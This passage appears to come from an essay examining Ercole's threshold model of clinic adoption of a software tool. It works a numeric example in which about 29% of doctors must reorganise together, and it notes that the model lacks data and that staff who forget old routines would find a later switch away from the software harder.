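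In the model, a clinic benefits as a whole only if its effective adoption passes a threshold. Effective adoption is an average across the doctors, where a doctor who reorganises their work counts as 1 and a doctor who only uses the tool counts as a fraction. Suppose the fraction is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. If every doctor only uses the tool, effective adoption is 0.3 and the clinic misses the wider benefit. About 29% of the doctors would have to reorganise together to reach the threshold, and any doctor who went first would bear the disruption for no benefit.

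If Ercole is right, the first step of the argument will happen more slowly in hospitals than in software companies, and the old way of working will survive because nobody has dismantled it. But a hospital could still lose the option of a better clinic, and its managers might not notice because every doctor would be using the tool. Like the other model of delegation, this one has no data to support it. Hospitals could test it by counting how many clinics changed their appointment schedules after the software arrived.

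Ercole also assumes that once a clinic passes the threshold, its staff begin to forget the old routines. He treats this as an advantage because it makes the next attempt to reorganise easier, even if the first one fails. But if the clinic later had to work without the software, the forgetting would make that switch harder.
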